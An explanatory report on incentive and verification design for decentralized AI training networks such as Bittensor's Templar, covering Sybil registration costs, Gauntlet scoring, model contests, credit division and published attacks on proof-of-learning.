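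Verified accounts are the only remedy in the table that tries to limit each person to one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. However, somebody has to check that each applicant is new, often by hand or in person, and cancel lost or stolen identities. A network that did this would also give up much of what makes it permissionless.

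The other remedies let a well-resourced party have several identities. This may be acceptable for pay, because someone who does ten people's work under ten names has arguably earned ten people's pay. It is more worrying for votes and averages, where the protection often depends on most participants being independent.

### Registration on Bittensor

Bittensor charges a registration fee and limits the number of slots. To join a subnet, a contributor registers a hotkey, which is a key for everyday signing, and pays the fee from a separate wallet key. The hotkey then gets a numbered slot. According to Learn Bittensor's *Mining in Bittensor*, each slot in a subnet must have its own hotkey, but the rules do not require each hotkey to have a different owner. The main settings, as documented in mid-2026, are below.

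| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Change in price after each registration | Rises by 26% |
| Fall in price over time | Halves every 360 blocks (72 minutes) |
| Lowest and highest price | 0.0005 and 100 TAO |
| Slots | 256, of which validators can hold at most 64 |
| Protection from removal for newcomers | 4,096 blocks (about 13.7 hours) |
| Share of the price kept as a deposit | None |

When a subnet is full, each new registration removes the identity that earns least, whether it is a miner or a validator. Newcomers are immune at first, but according to Bittensor's *Mining*, if everybody is immune, the lowest earner is still removed. The subnet owner's hotkey is permanently immune. Owners can change most of these settings and cut the number of slots to 64.

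The rising price makes it expensive to register many identities at once. If the price starts at 1 TAO, the tenth identity costs 8 TAO and all ten cost about 35 TAO. But the price falls between registrations. Bittensor's *burn increase mult* gives a formula for the pace at which the rises and falls cancel out, which is one registration every 120 blocks (24 minutes) under the default settings. At that pace, an attacker could buy ten identities for 10 TAO in under four hours if nobody else registered in the meantime. The attacker could hold about 34 idle slots this way before the first lost its immunity.

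A more basic limitation of the fee is that successful contributors can easily afford it. *τemplar* reports that top miners on Templar earned up to 28 TAO a day, so a miner earning that much could recover even the maximum fee in four days. A new identity on Templar is expensive mainly because it has to keep earning. *τemplar* warns that miners who run only the default code will lose their slots, and that miners need powerful H100 processors. These demands keep out idle identities, along with most people who own a single ordinary graphics card.

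#### Turning the fee into a deposit

Once a contributor has paid the fee, misbehaving puts only future earnings at risk. Bittensor acknowledges this gap in *Registration burn* and has introduced an optional deposit to fill it. According to *Miner registration collateral*, from the Bittensor data site taostats, the feature is live but off by default, and a subnet owner can choose to lock up to 95% of the registration price.

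Bittensor's *Registration collateral* gives an example in which registering costs 10 TAO and 80% of that is locked as a deposit. The contributor loses 2 TAO immediately, and the other 8 buy the subnet's own token, which is locked. Each token the contributor then earns by mining releases one locked token. If validators decide that the contributor is cheating and stop scoring it, its earnings stop and the rest of the deposit stays locked. Starting again with a new hotkey costs the full price, including a new deposit.

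At the same price, a deposit never costs a cheat more than an ordinary fee, although the documentation presents the deposit as a deterrent to Sybils. Suppose a cheat earns 5 TAO before validators detect the cheating. With an ordinary fee of 10 TAO, the cheat loses 5 TAO overall. With a deposit of 10 TAO, the same earnings also release 5 TAO of locked tokens (if their price holds steady), so the cheat breaks even. A deposit is useful mainly because honest contributors eventually get most of their money back, so an owner can charge a much higher price without driving them away, though they still need to have the money at the start.

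### When splitting pays

Gauntlet's reward formula is also meant to discourage contributors from splitting their hardware across several identities. It subtracts the lowest score in the group from each contributor's score, squares the result, and divides the pay in proportion to these squares. Lidin and colleagues would rather someone with ten GPUs (graphics processors) produced one good update than registered ten identities.

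Squaring achieves this only if scores rise quickly enough with computing power. Suppose a contributor with *g* GPUs gets a score of *g*^*a*, and ignore the subtraction for now. Ten GPUs under one identity have a squared score of (10^*a*)² = 10^(2*a*). The same GPUs split across ten identities have squared scores that add up to 10 × 1² = 10. Splitting therefore gives a higher total when 10^(2*a*) is less than 10, that is, when *a* is below 0.5.

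When *a* is below 0.5, doubling the number of GPUs raises the score by less than 41%, and ten small identities earn more than one large one. The single identity earns ten times as much as the ten together when *a* is 1, but only about a third as much when *a* is 0.25. Squaring the score does help, because without it splitting would be profitable for any *a* below 1. Lidin and colleagues do not estimate *a*. It probably falls as a contributor grows, because each additional batch of text reduces the noise in an update by less than the one before.

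The calculation leaves out several parts of Gauntlet. Scores depend on a rating that comes from ranking contributors against one another, so extra GPUs may lift a contributor past a rival or make no difference, and no single value of *a* can describe both cases. Gauntlet also subtracts the lowest score in the group, which can reverse the result. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and the lowest score is 0.9. The ten small identities together get 10 × (1 − 0.9)² = 0.1, while the single large one gets (10^0.3 − 0.9)², or about 1.2. Splitting then earns about a twelfth as much as keeping one identity, rather than the two and a half times as much that the simple formula gives.

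The limit on averaged contributors, however, gives anyone who wants influence rather than money a reason to use several identities. One identity with ten GPUs can hold only one of the 15 places in the average. Ten identities could hold ten places if their scores were high enough, so an attacker might accept lower pay for more control.

The calculation also assumes that each small identity does its own training. If ten identities could all submit the work of the full ten GPUs, with small changes to hide the copying, each would earn the large contributor's reward, and splitting would be profitable at any value of *a*. Gauntlet assigns different text to each identity and tests whether the update fits that text, so the defence against splitting is only as reliable as the test.

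### How many owners are behind the identities

The public ledger shows what every wallet does but not who owns it, so measurements of Sybil activity on Bittensor are indirect. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets up to February 2025. On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. If one person owned several of those wallets, ownership was even more concentrated. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company, and their data predates a major change to how Bittensor values subnets.

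Their figures also show that miners' rewards were much more evenly spread than validators'. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one wallet gets everything, miners averaged 0.53 and validators 0.98. The lower figure for miners does not necessarily mean that rewards were shared among more owners, because one owner who spread the same work over fifty identities would also make the rewards look more equal.

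Wallet keys and internet addresses can also help identify slots controlled by the same person. taostats' *Subnet Distribution Data* breaks down a subnet's miners by both. One person probably controls all the slots that share a wallet key, but that person can also spread slots over several keys. A shared internet address may belong to a hosting company with many customers, and a careful attacker would use a different address for each identity.

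FlowSniper Research's *The Coordination Map* (2026) looked instead for wallets that act at the same time more often than chance would explain. It examined 8.1 million staking events over roughly ten months and found 420 groups, but dismissed 285 as crowds leaving a declining subnet together. In the clearest remaining case, two wallets moved stake 14,311 times, and 96% of those moves came within five blocks (one minute) of each other. The two were probably under common control, though FlowSniper Research notes that this does not prove who owned them. The study covers only staking, so it cannot show how many miners have duplicate identities.

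Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities whose updates entered Covenant-72B. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* (2026) reported these as "more than 70 contributors". Lidin and colleagues call the count a lower bound on the number of participants, because a slot can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several slots, so the number of participants could be higher or lower than 70.

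## Scoring what a contributor adds

Gauntlet, the scoring system on Bittensor's Templar subnet, must score updates from unknown contributors who may have registered several times. A validator could check either that a contributor ran the prescribed training steps on the prescribed text, or that the update improves the model, regardless of how the contributor produced it.

Lidin and colleagues chose to reward improvement because they want contributors to compete, for example by writing faster code. Measuring improvement also takes little compute, because the validator runs the model on some text with and without the update and doesn't have to repeat any training. But rewarding improvement also rewards contributors who copy others, so Gauntlet needs a separate test for copying.

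### How Gauntlet judges an update

Training runs in fixed-length rounds, and contributors must upload their updates during a short window at the end of each round. The validator then fully evaluates a few randomly chosen contributors and runs quick checks on a larger number.

#### The loss before and after

In the full evaluation, the validator measures the shared model's loss, L, on a random sample of training text, D. It then applies one contributor's update, Δ, to a copy of the weights, θ, and measures the loss again:

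LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β·sign(Δ), D)

A positive score means the update lowered the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every weight that changes moves by the same small amount, β. The shared model moves the same way after averaging, but with step size α. Lidin and colleagues set β lower than α because one contributor's update is noisier than an average of many. When they tried larger test steps, good updates were more likely to get negative scores, and the ranking of contributors became less consistent.

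#### From scores to ratings

LossScores vary a lot from round to round, even when a contributor does the same thing every time. The validator also can't evaluate everyone in every round, so it would often have to compare scores from different rounds. Rankings within a single round were more reliable, and contributors who processed more text tended to rank higher. Gauntlet therefore treats each evaluation as a match and uses the ranking to update the contributors' ratings in OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

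*OpenSkill* (Joshy, 2024) stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. For most purposes, Joshy recommends the Plackett–Luce version, which treats a ranking as a series of draws. Players with higher ratings are more likely to win first place, then the remaining players compete for second place, and so on. After the match, players who finished higher than expected gain rating and the others lose some.

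If five players start with equal ratings and equal uncertainty, their ratings change in the proportions +0.80, +0.55, +0.22, −0.28 and −1.28, from first place to last. Coming last therefore lowers a rating more than coming first raises it. The changes are larger when the ratings are uncertain, so a newcomer's rating can rise or fall quickly. Only the ranking affects the ratings, so a contributor whose update is slightly better than the next one gains as much as if it were far better.

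Ratings need several matches to become useful. In Joshy's test on the video game Overwatch, OpenSkill predicted 88% of winners when every player had at least two matches on record, but only 71% when the minimum was one match.

#### Assigned text and random text

To detect copying, Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own text in every round. Training on a passage normally lowers the loss on that passage more than on other text, so an honest update should have a higher LossScore on the contributor's assigned text than on random text. The validator checks which score is higher and keeps a running average, *m*:

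*m* ← γ*m* + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

The sign is +1 when the model's performance improved more on the assigned text and −1 when it improved more on the random text. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the average changes. An honest contributor should have a positive *m*. Someone who copies a neighbour's update has trained on neither sample, so the two signs are close to equally likely and *m* stays near zero.

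Chance still affects *m*. If γ is 0.9, a copyist's *m* has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so roughly one copyist in six has an *m* above 0.23 at any moment. An honest contributor who passes the test 80% of the time averages 0.6. The difference is clear over many evaluations but can be small after a few.

The test also doesn't account for how much better the update fits the assigned text. A contributor who obtained someone else's file early enough could copy it, add a little training on their own assigned text, and might pass with a fraction of the computation that honest work requires. Lidin and colleagues don't report testing this.

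BlockZero, another training network, makes copying harder by controlling when contributors can see one another's files. According to BlockZero's *Proof of Loss Incentives*, every contributor must first publish a hash of its file. Nobody reveals a file until all the hashes are on the blockchain, and by then it's too late to commit to a copy. However, this can't stop one person from committing slightly altered versions of the same work under several names. Gauntlet's assigned text is meant to catch this kind of duplication.

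#### Quick checks and the 0.75 penalty

The quick checks cover more contributors because they don't require running the model. A contributor fails if its update is missing, arrives outside the window or has the wrong format. It also fails if its copy of the model has drifted too far from the validator's. To measure drift, each contributor sends two weights from each of the model's tensors (blocks of numbers), and the validator computes

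SyncScore = (1 / α*N*) × Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(contributor)|

where *N* is the number of weights sent. Each round moves a weight by at most α, so dividing the average gap by α gives a rough count of missed rounds. A contributor fails if the result is above 3. The count can be too low, because a weight that moved up in one missed round and down in the next is back where it started. The check also relies on numbers that the contributor reports, so someone with an outdated model could send up-to-date weights copied from elsewhere.

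Each failure multiplies *m* by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its original value. The validator includes the current top contributors in every round of quick checks, because their updates go into the model.

#### The reward

The final score is *m* multiplied by the OpenSkill rating. Each contributor's share of the pay is then

share = (score − lowest score)² / sum of (score − lowest score)² over all contributors

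A contributor needs both a good rating and a good *m* to earn much. A copyist may have an excellent rating, but multiplying it by an *m* near zero gives a score near zero.

### One contributor's round

Suppose a contributor has a rating of 20 and an *m* of 0.50, and γ is 0.9. The validator selects it and four others for evaluation and measures these losses.

| | Assigned text | Random text |
|---|---|---|
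| Loss before the update | 2.905 | 2.900 |
| Loss after the update | 2.899 | 2.896 |
| LossScore | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The model improved more on the assigned text than on the random text, so *m* rises to 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The contributor's score of 0.004 on the random text is the second best of the five, and its rating rises to, say, 21. Its final score is 0.55 × 21 = 11.55. If the lowest score in the network is 2 and the squared differences from that score add up to 2,000, the contributor's share of the pay is (11.55 − 2)² / 2,000, or 4.6%.

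In the next round, the contributor uploads its file late. The 25% penalty cuts *m* to 0.41 and the score to 8.66. If everyone else's score stays the same, the contributor's share falls to 2.3%. This halves its pay, because subtracting the lowest score and squaring the result magnify the penalty. The contributor would need three successful evaluations to bring *m* back above 0.55.

Suppose a copyist has the same rating of 21 but an *m* of zero. Its score would be 0, the lowest in the network, so it would earn nothing. But if another contributor scored −4, the copyist's difference from the lowest score would be 4 and the honest contributor's would be 15.55. The copyist would then earn about 7% as much as the honest contributor for doing no work.

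Subtracting the lowest score creates another opportunity to cheat. Suppose two contributors score 10 and 5. If the lowest score is 0, the squared differences are 100 and 25, so the first contributor earns four times as much as the second. If someone registers an identity and deliberately gets it a score of −20, the squared differences become 900 and 625, and the first earns only 1.4 times as much. A group of weak contributors might find that worth the price of a slot.

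### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model, Templar-1B, over 20,000 rounds on web text selected for educational value. Anyone could register, with any hardware. The standard software processed about 400,000 tokens per contributor per round, but a single H100 processor could handle more in that time.

The validator fully evaluated only five contributors in each round. If contributors held 250 of the default 256 slots and the validator chose among them at random, it would evaluate each one about once every 50 rounds. By chance, about one in twenty would wait more than 150 rounds for an evaluation. The late contributor in the example would typically need about 150 rounds to recover from one mistake.

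Because evaluation is sparse, at least 10 of the 15 updates averaged each round had also not passed a loss test that round. Gauntlet included them because of their senders' earlier results. It therefore works more like a reputation system than an inspection of each update, and a contributor with a high rating can send bad updates until their next evaluation.

For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a model of the same size centrally with AdamW, using 15 workers that each processed 400,000 tokens per step. They also list published results for DeMo, the compressed training method that Templar-1B used. The scores are percentages of correct answers. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and ARC-E is the easier counterpart of ARC-C.

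| Model | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW, centralized | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo, published result | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

Templar-1B matched the centralized model after the same number of updates. This is good evidence that paying strangers for improvement can produce a normal model, but not that doing so is efficient. Templar-1B may have used up to two-thirds more text than the centralized model, and nobody knows the true amount because contributors could choose how much to process. The comparison also leaves out the work of everyone outside the top 15 contributors. If 250 contributors had each done the standard amount of work, the network would have used only 6% of the total.

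Templar-1B's loss fell faster than the centralized model's in the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues suggest that contributors were processing extra text or tuning their settings to get an immediate improvement. The two models also used different optimizers, and each was trained only once, so the cause of the faster early drop is uncertain.

A separate simulation tested the ratings on three contributors. One did the standard work, one processed twice as much text, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from its outdated model. Their LossScores fluctuated, but their ratings soon separated in the expected order. The simulation did not include a copyist or anyone else trying to deceive the validator.

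### Contests between complete models

Before Gauntlet, Bittensor's Subnet 9 rewarded improvement more simply. Contributors trained entire models on their own and published them, and validators paid the owner of the best one. *LLM pretraining* (2024), a paper from Macrocosmos, which runs the subnet, describes this contest, which began in November 2023.

Validators tested the models on batches of text drawn at random from a huge public dataset. On each batch, they compared the perplexity of every pair of models and gave the older model a 0.5% advantage. If the older model's perplexity was 10.00, a newer one had to get below 9.95 to win. Without this margin, someone could download the leading model, change it slightly and collect the reward.

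The validators converted each model's share of wins into pay with a formula that strongly favoured the leader. A model that won 5% more of its comparisons than another received about 148 times the weight, and in practice about 96% of the total went to the best model. Anyone could continue training from the published leader, so contributors built on one another's work, but almost all the pay went to the latest winner.

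Winner-takes-all pay removes most of the benefit of registering many identities, since only one model can win. It also removes the need to divide credit for a model among contributors. But every competitor has to be able to train the whole model alone, and the losers' computation contributes nothing to the result.

#### Teutonic's duels

This kind of contest returned in 2026 with a better statistical test. TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* recounts that a new operator rebuilt Subnet 3 as Teutonic after Templar's developers left. The first competition ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026 and produced Teutonic-I, an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Contributors downloaded the current best checkpoint, called the king, and trained it further with whatever data and hardware they liked. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* explains how a challenger could replace the king.

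1. A number from the blockchain determines which passages of text the validator uses, so nobody can choose them.
2. The validator measures both models' losses on the same passages and subtracts the challenger's loss from the king's on each one.
3. It draws 10,000 new samples from these differences, with repeats allowed, and computes the average of each sample. This technique, called bootstrapping, estimates how much the average could vary by chance.
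4. The challenger wins only if the lower confidence bound, at a significance level of 0.001, is above 0.0015.

For example, if the differences had a standard deviation of 0.05 over 10,000 passages, a challenger would need an average improvement of about 0.003 to win. An exact copy of the king has a difference of zero on every passage, so it can never win.

Challengers won 203 of the competition's 2,163 duels. Even if every challenger had been exactly at the threshold, chance would have produced only about two winners, so nearly all of these improvements were probably real, at least on the text that the validator used. Teutonic-I averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for the much larger Covenant-72B.

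A lower loss did not always mean a better model, however. dendriteholdings identifies the 191st king as the best checkpoint, although 12 later kings won their duels. The operator adjusted the mixture of test text during the competition, which may partly explain this. The high benchmark scores are also hard to interpret because contributors could train on anything, and dendriteholdings doesn't document the test data or whether anyone checked the training text for benchmark questions.

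### Dividing credit for joint work

When contributors improve a model together, their updates can overlap. Suppose A's update lowers the loss by 6 units, B uploads a copy of it, and C's different update lowers the loss by 4. The three updates together lower it by 10, because the copy adds nothing. Three ways of dividing the credit produce very different results.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
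| Test each update alone | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Remove each update from the group | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Gauntlet's LossScore tests each update alone, so it pays for the same improvement twice. Removing one update at a time gives A and B nothing, since each is redundant while the other is there. The Shapley value comes from game theory. It imagines the contributors joining one by one and averages what each adds over every possible order. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) gives the formula for contributor *i* in a group of *n*:

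φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include *i*, and u(S) is the improvement S achieves. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*.

Shapley values always add up to the total improvement, which makes them attractive for dividing a fixed sum of money. They also remove the profit from uploading one update under two names, because the two identities split the original reward. But if a stranger copies the update, the original contributor loses half of its pay, so a network would still need a way to find out who did the work.

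The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Fifteen contributors can form 32,768 different groups, and an exact calculation has to evaluate all of them. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) describes a version for networks without a central server in which a machine with 15 neighbours would need 65,551 model evaluations per round, compared with 31 if it removed one neighbour at a time. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) gives a figure of 10!, or 3,628,800, retrainings for ten contributors, but this counts every order in which they could join. They can form only 1,024 different groups, so a program that saved its results would need far fewer retrainings. Combining the existing updates instead of retraining the model reduces the computation much further, as does sampling some of the joining orders, but everyone would still have to agree on the test data.

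#### Credit across a pipeline

Credit is harder to assign in a pipeline, where validators can't test one contributor's work alone. Macrocosmos had this problem when it replaced its contest on Subnet 9 with IOTA, a system in which contributors train one model together. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) planned to pay contributors a fixed amount for each batch they processed, with validators secretly repeating some of the work to check it. This rewards the prescribed work, and Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves contributors no room to improve the training method.

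They also propose CLASP, a way to measure each contributor's effect on the loss, but left it out of the first release. A central server sends each batch of text through a random path of contributors, one for each group of layers, and records the final loss. CLASP then averages the losses of the batches each contributor processed and looks for unusually high averages.

In a toy simulation with five layers and five contributors per layer, the normal loss was 4.5, and a malicious contributor raised the loss on its batches by 10%, to 4.95. If there is one such contributor, its average loss is 4.95. Honest contributors in the other layers average 4.59, because one-fifth of their batches also pass through it. The four honest contributors in its own layer average 4.5, because none of their batches do. CLASP easily identifies the malicious contributor, but using it to set pay would be unfair, because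 honest contributors score better merely for sharing a layer with a malicious one.

CLASP also assumes that the reported losses are accurate and that contributors in different layers don't collude. The last layer computes the loss, so a contributor there could lie about it. Quinque and colleagues suggest having that contributor submit its most likely predictions so that validators could compute the loss themselves.

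### When contributors optimize the score

Any of these systems may lead contributors to raise their scores in ways that don't improve the model. Bittensor's *Anatomy of Incentive Mechanism* tells subnet creators to plan for miners' "relentless tendency to optimize their scores".

This tendency can be useful. Grail, a reinforcement-learning subnet from the same developers as Templar, pays contributors to generate answers for a model to learn from. Templar Research's *grail-v0* reports that one A100 processor running the standard software produced about 128 answers per time window, while the top contributor produced more than 7,000. That contributor probably used many processors as well as better software, but the network got more usable data either way.

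Fixed tests encourage contributors to optimize for the test questions rather than for general ability. One Bittensor contest to compress a large model into a smaller one used the same mathematics and programming questions every round. According to its developers, contributors got high scores by learning to answer those questions, but their results on outside tests did not improve. The developers responded by generating new questions each round from a number on the blockchain.

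Subnet 9 and Teutonic reduce this problem by drawing passages from datasets too large to memorize. A contributor can still specialize in one kind of text, and Subnet 9's results suggest that this happened. The table compares the perplexities of Subnet 9's best 7-billion-parameter model and Falcon-7B (lower is better).

| Model | WikiText-103 | Falcon RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet 9's best | 7.08 | 13.65 | 8.59 |
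| Falcon-7B | 6.56 | 11.06 | 9.94 |

Subnet 9's model beat Falcon-7B only on FineWeb-Edu, the dataset the validators were using. Macrocosmos nevertheless concludes that the model matched Falcon-7B on every test. Falcon-7B had an advantage on RefinedWeb, which its developers created, but that doesn't explain the result on WikiText-103. Macrocosmos concedes that contributors had no incentive to train on anything except the dataset they were judged on, and planned to add other tests.

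Macrocosmos also describes contributors who held back their better models. The most profitable strategy was to publish a model just good enough to lead and release the next only after losing first place. The company planned to shrink the 0.5% margin over time and ran a parallel contest with a margin of 0.1%. A smaller margin makes it easier to overtake a leader who is holding back, but also to win with a trivial change to someone else's model.

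A leader could also sabotage its own published weights. Macrocosmos knew of two ways to alter some of the weights so that a model's predictions stayed almost the same but further training failed. The model would keep its high score but be useless to competitors and to the subnet's aim of steady improvement. Macrocosmos responded by monitoring for such models and trying the attacks itself.

Gauntlet avoids hoarding by paying for a new update every round, but this creates an incentive to lower the loss immediately, which isn't always best for a long run. For example, reducing the step size often makes the loss drop quickly but can slow later progress. Lidin and colleagues count contributors' tuning for immediate gains as a success, but they report a lead over the centralized model only for the first half of the run, and the final benchmark scores were about equal. This could be because some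 contributors traded later progress for early gains, though the different optimizers could also explain it.

The designers have kept changing the rules as contributors adapt. Templar's developers revised the scoring after some contributors learned to do less work and rely on old ratings, and others fell out of sync with the shared model. TAO Daily reports that between training runs, the subnet withheld 95% of the contributors' usual pay, gave the rest to a single winner, and withheld everything if it detected cheating.

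Rewarding improvement can still make sense despite these cases. Centralized developers also train their models to reduce the loss on chosen text, so a contributor who reduces it honestly is doing what the developer wants. Most of the documented problems came from narrow test data, winner-takes-all pay or infrequent evaluation, and designers can change all three. Updates that reduce the loss now but hurt the model later are harder to prevent, because no one can measure an update's long-term effect at the end of the round in which it arrives.

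Paying for improvement also leaves the operator unsure how much work contributors have done. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from Templar's developers, says that the developers could only estimate how many tokens a later run had processed, because contributors send updates but no records of their training. When the developers noticed that contributors had become faster, they shortened the rounds. This made the estimates more reliable and the run quicker, but it also reduced the reward for being fast and gave contributors with slower machines less time.

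## Proof-of-learning and how it has been forged

Contributors could show how much work they did by keeping a record of their training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a record that other people could check by repeating small parts of the training and comparing the results. It was meant to help the owner of a stolen model prove in court who trained it, and to let someone who hires other people's machines confirm that each machine did its share.

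### What goes into the proof

The person or company that wants to prove its work, called the prover, saves four things while it trains:

- checkpoints of the weights, one every *k* steps
- the order of the data, meaning which examples it used at each step
- a signature of those examples, so that it can't swap them for others later
- the hyperparameters (settings such as the batch size and step size), along with the model's design, optimizer and loss function

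The prover encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a date, for instance on a public ledger. A thief who copies the record can only publish it with a later date.

The training doesn't change, so the main overhead is storage. Jia and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, which they trained for 78,000 steps. Saving a checkpoint at every step would take about 84 gigabytes, but saving one per epoch (a full pass through the training images, here 390 steps) takes about 216 megabytes.

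### How a verifier checks it

1. The verifier examines the starting weights. If the prover claims to have started from random numbers, a statistical test compares each layer's weights with the distribution that the prover says it used. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
2. The verifier measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and selects the *Q* intervals in each epoch where the weights moved furthest.
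3. For each selected interval, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, confirms the signatures of the data and repeats the *k* training steps. This produces weights W′.
4. The verifier measures the distance between W′ and the checkpoint W that the prover claims to have reached. It accepts the interval if d(W′, W) ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerance. A single failure means that it rejects the whole proof.

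The test of the starting weights is sensitive enough that ResNet-20's weights failed it after an average of seven training steps. This makes it hard for a thief to present a finished model as a random start.

#### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

As in Psyche, repeating the same training steps rarely gives identical weights. The hardware introduces small differences, each of which slightly changes the next gradient, so the gap between the weights grows.

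Jia and colleagues measured how far a repeated training run ends up from the original when both use the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and expressed the gap as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The gap was 0.001 when they repeated one step at a time and 0.955 when they repeated the whole run, so the full copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations reduced the whole-run gap to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Deterministic operations didn't help with ResNet-50, a larger model.

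A verifier therefore has to check short intervals. The tolerance must be larger than the noise in honest training but much smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

#### Why it checks the largest movements

Repeating every interval would take as much computation as the original training. Checking a few at random takes far less, but it can miss a simple fraud in which a thief briefly trains a new model from a random start and then splices the stolen model onto the end of the record. The only false step is the jump from the new model to the stolen one. If the verifier checked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random, it would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump.

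But the jump is much larger than any honest step, so a verifier can find it with the same amount of work by checking the largest step in each of the 200 epochs. Jia and colleagues recognised that a forger who knew *Q* could keep the jump from being checked by including *Q* honest but unusually large steps. They suggested adding some random checks or testing the model's accuracy at intervals.

### Four kinds of forgery

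A forgery, or spoof, is worthwhile only if it costs less than honest training. Jia and colleagues distinguish four kinds.

| Kind of spoofing | What the forger produces |
|---|---|
| Retraining-based | An exact copy of the original proof |
| Stochastic | A different but genuine series of training steps that ends at the same weights |
| Structurally correct | A record in the right format that contains false steps but passes the check |
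| Distillation-based | A genuine series of steps that ends at a slightly different model with the same performance |

The method's security depends on all four costing at least as much as training. The main argument for this concerns a forger who has the final weights and works backwards. An ordinary training step is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇L(Wₜ₋₁)

where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The forger knows Wₜ and has to find Wₜ₋₁. The gradient depends on the unknown weights, so there is no known formula for the answer, and testing a single guess takes about as much computation as an honest step. When Jia and colleagues worked backwards through 50 steps, the weights they reached also failed the test for a random start.

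They present this as a conjecture because they could not prove it. It also covers only forgers who try to reconstruct genuine training steps. Someone attempting a structurally correct spoof needs only a record that the verifier will accept.

### Forging a proof with altered images

Later that year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged proofs that passed the check using less computation than training requires. They exploited the assumption that a forger would gain nothing from editing the training data. Jia and colleagues had allowed for such editing, and the verifier in an ownership dispute may never have seen the data before.

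The attack uses ideas from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier err. Here, the images were altered so that training on them barely changed the model. The forged checkpoints were also so close together that the verifier's results fell within the tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten classes from ImageNet, which has larger photographs. For each, they report how long a forged record had to be to pass, and the length at which forging took more work than training. On CIFAR-10, a record forged with their basic attack had to be more than 1,000 steps long to pass, and forging became more work than training at about 4,000 steps. If the work grows in proportion to the record's length, the easiest successful forgery took about a quarter as much work as training.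 The table gives the same estimate for each test.

| Data | Basic attack | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 38% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 17% | 3% |

The forgeries also worked when the forger and the honest prover used entirely different images from CIFAR-10, so a verifier couldn't catch the forger by comparing the two sets. A more direct attack, in which the forger trained honestly for a while and then tried to reach the stolen weights in one step, failed.

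### Forging a proof without training

All seven researchers who proposed proof-of-learning also co-wrote a paper presenting a second attack on it, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They agreed that the method was insecure but criticised the first attack for relying on checkpoint intervals of 100 steps and a loose tolerance. The earlier attack failed on CIFAR-100 when they reduced both by a factor of ten. They argued that the verifier, not the forger, should choose these settings. The objection is fair, though an interval of 100 steps is stricter than the one checkpoint per epoch that the original paper had presented as sufficient.

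Fang and colleagues found attacks that needed less computation and didn't depend on these settings or on access to the training data. They tested the attacks on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100.

One attack exploited a tolerance that was fixed for the whole run. If the weight change claimed for an interval and the change the verifier gets by repeating it are both much smaller than the tolerance, the difference between them is too, whether or not any training took place. A verifier that repeated every interval still accepted the false record. Fang and colleagues estimate that forging an interval takes no more computation than running the model forward once. An honest interval of *k* steps takes about 3*k* times as much, because each step also needs a backward pass, which takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Forging an interval therefore takes at most 3.3%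 as much computation as training when *k* is 10, and 0.3% when *k* is 100.

The other attack exploited the assumption that the largest movements represent the whole run. The forger trained honestly only for the five movements per epoch that the verifier would check, and made sure they were the largest, so the verifier never found a false one. If each movement is a single step and an epoch has 390 steps, the forger has to train honestly for only 1.3% of the run.

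#### A tolerance that shrinks

Fang and colleagues also proposed a repair, which limits the tolerance to the length of the claimed movement or the verifier's repeated one, whichever is shorter. Suppose the fixed tolerance is 0.008, a forger claims a movement of 0.001, and the verifier's repetition produces almost no movement. The difference of about 0.001 passes under the fixed rule but fails under the new one, because the tolerance is then close to zero. All the known attacks failed this test, while an honest model trained with a step size 100 times smaller than usual still passed.

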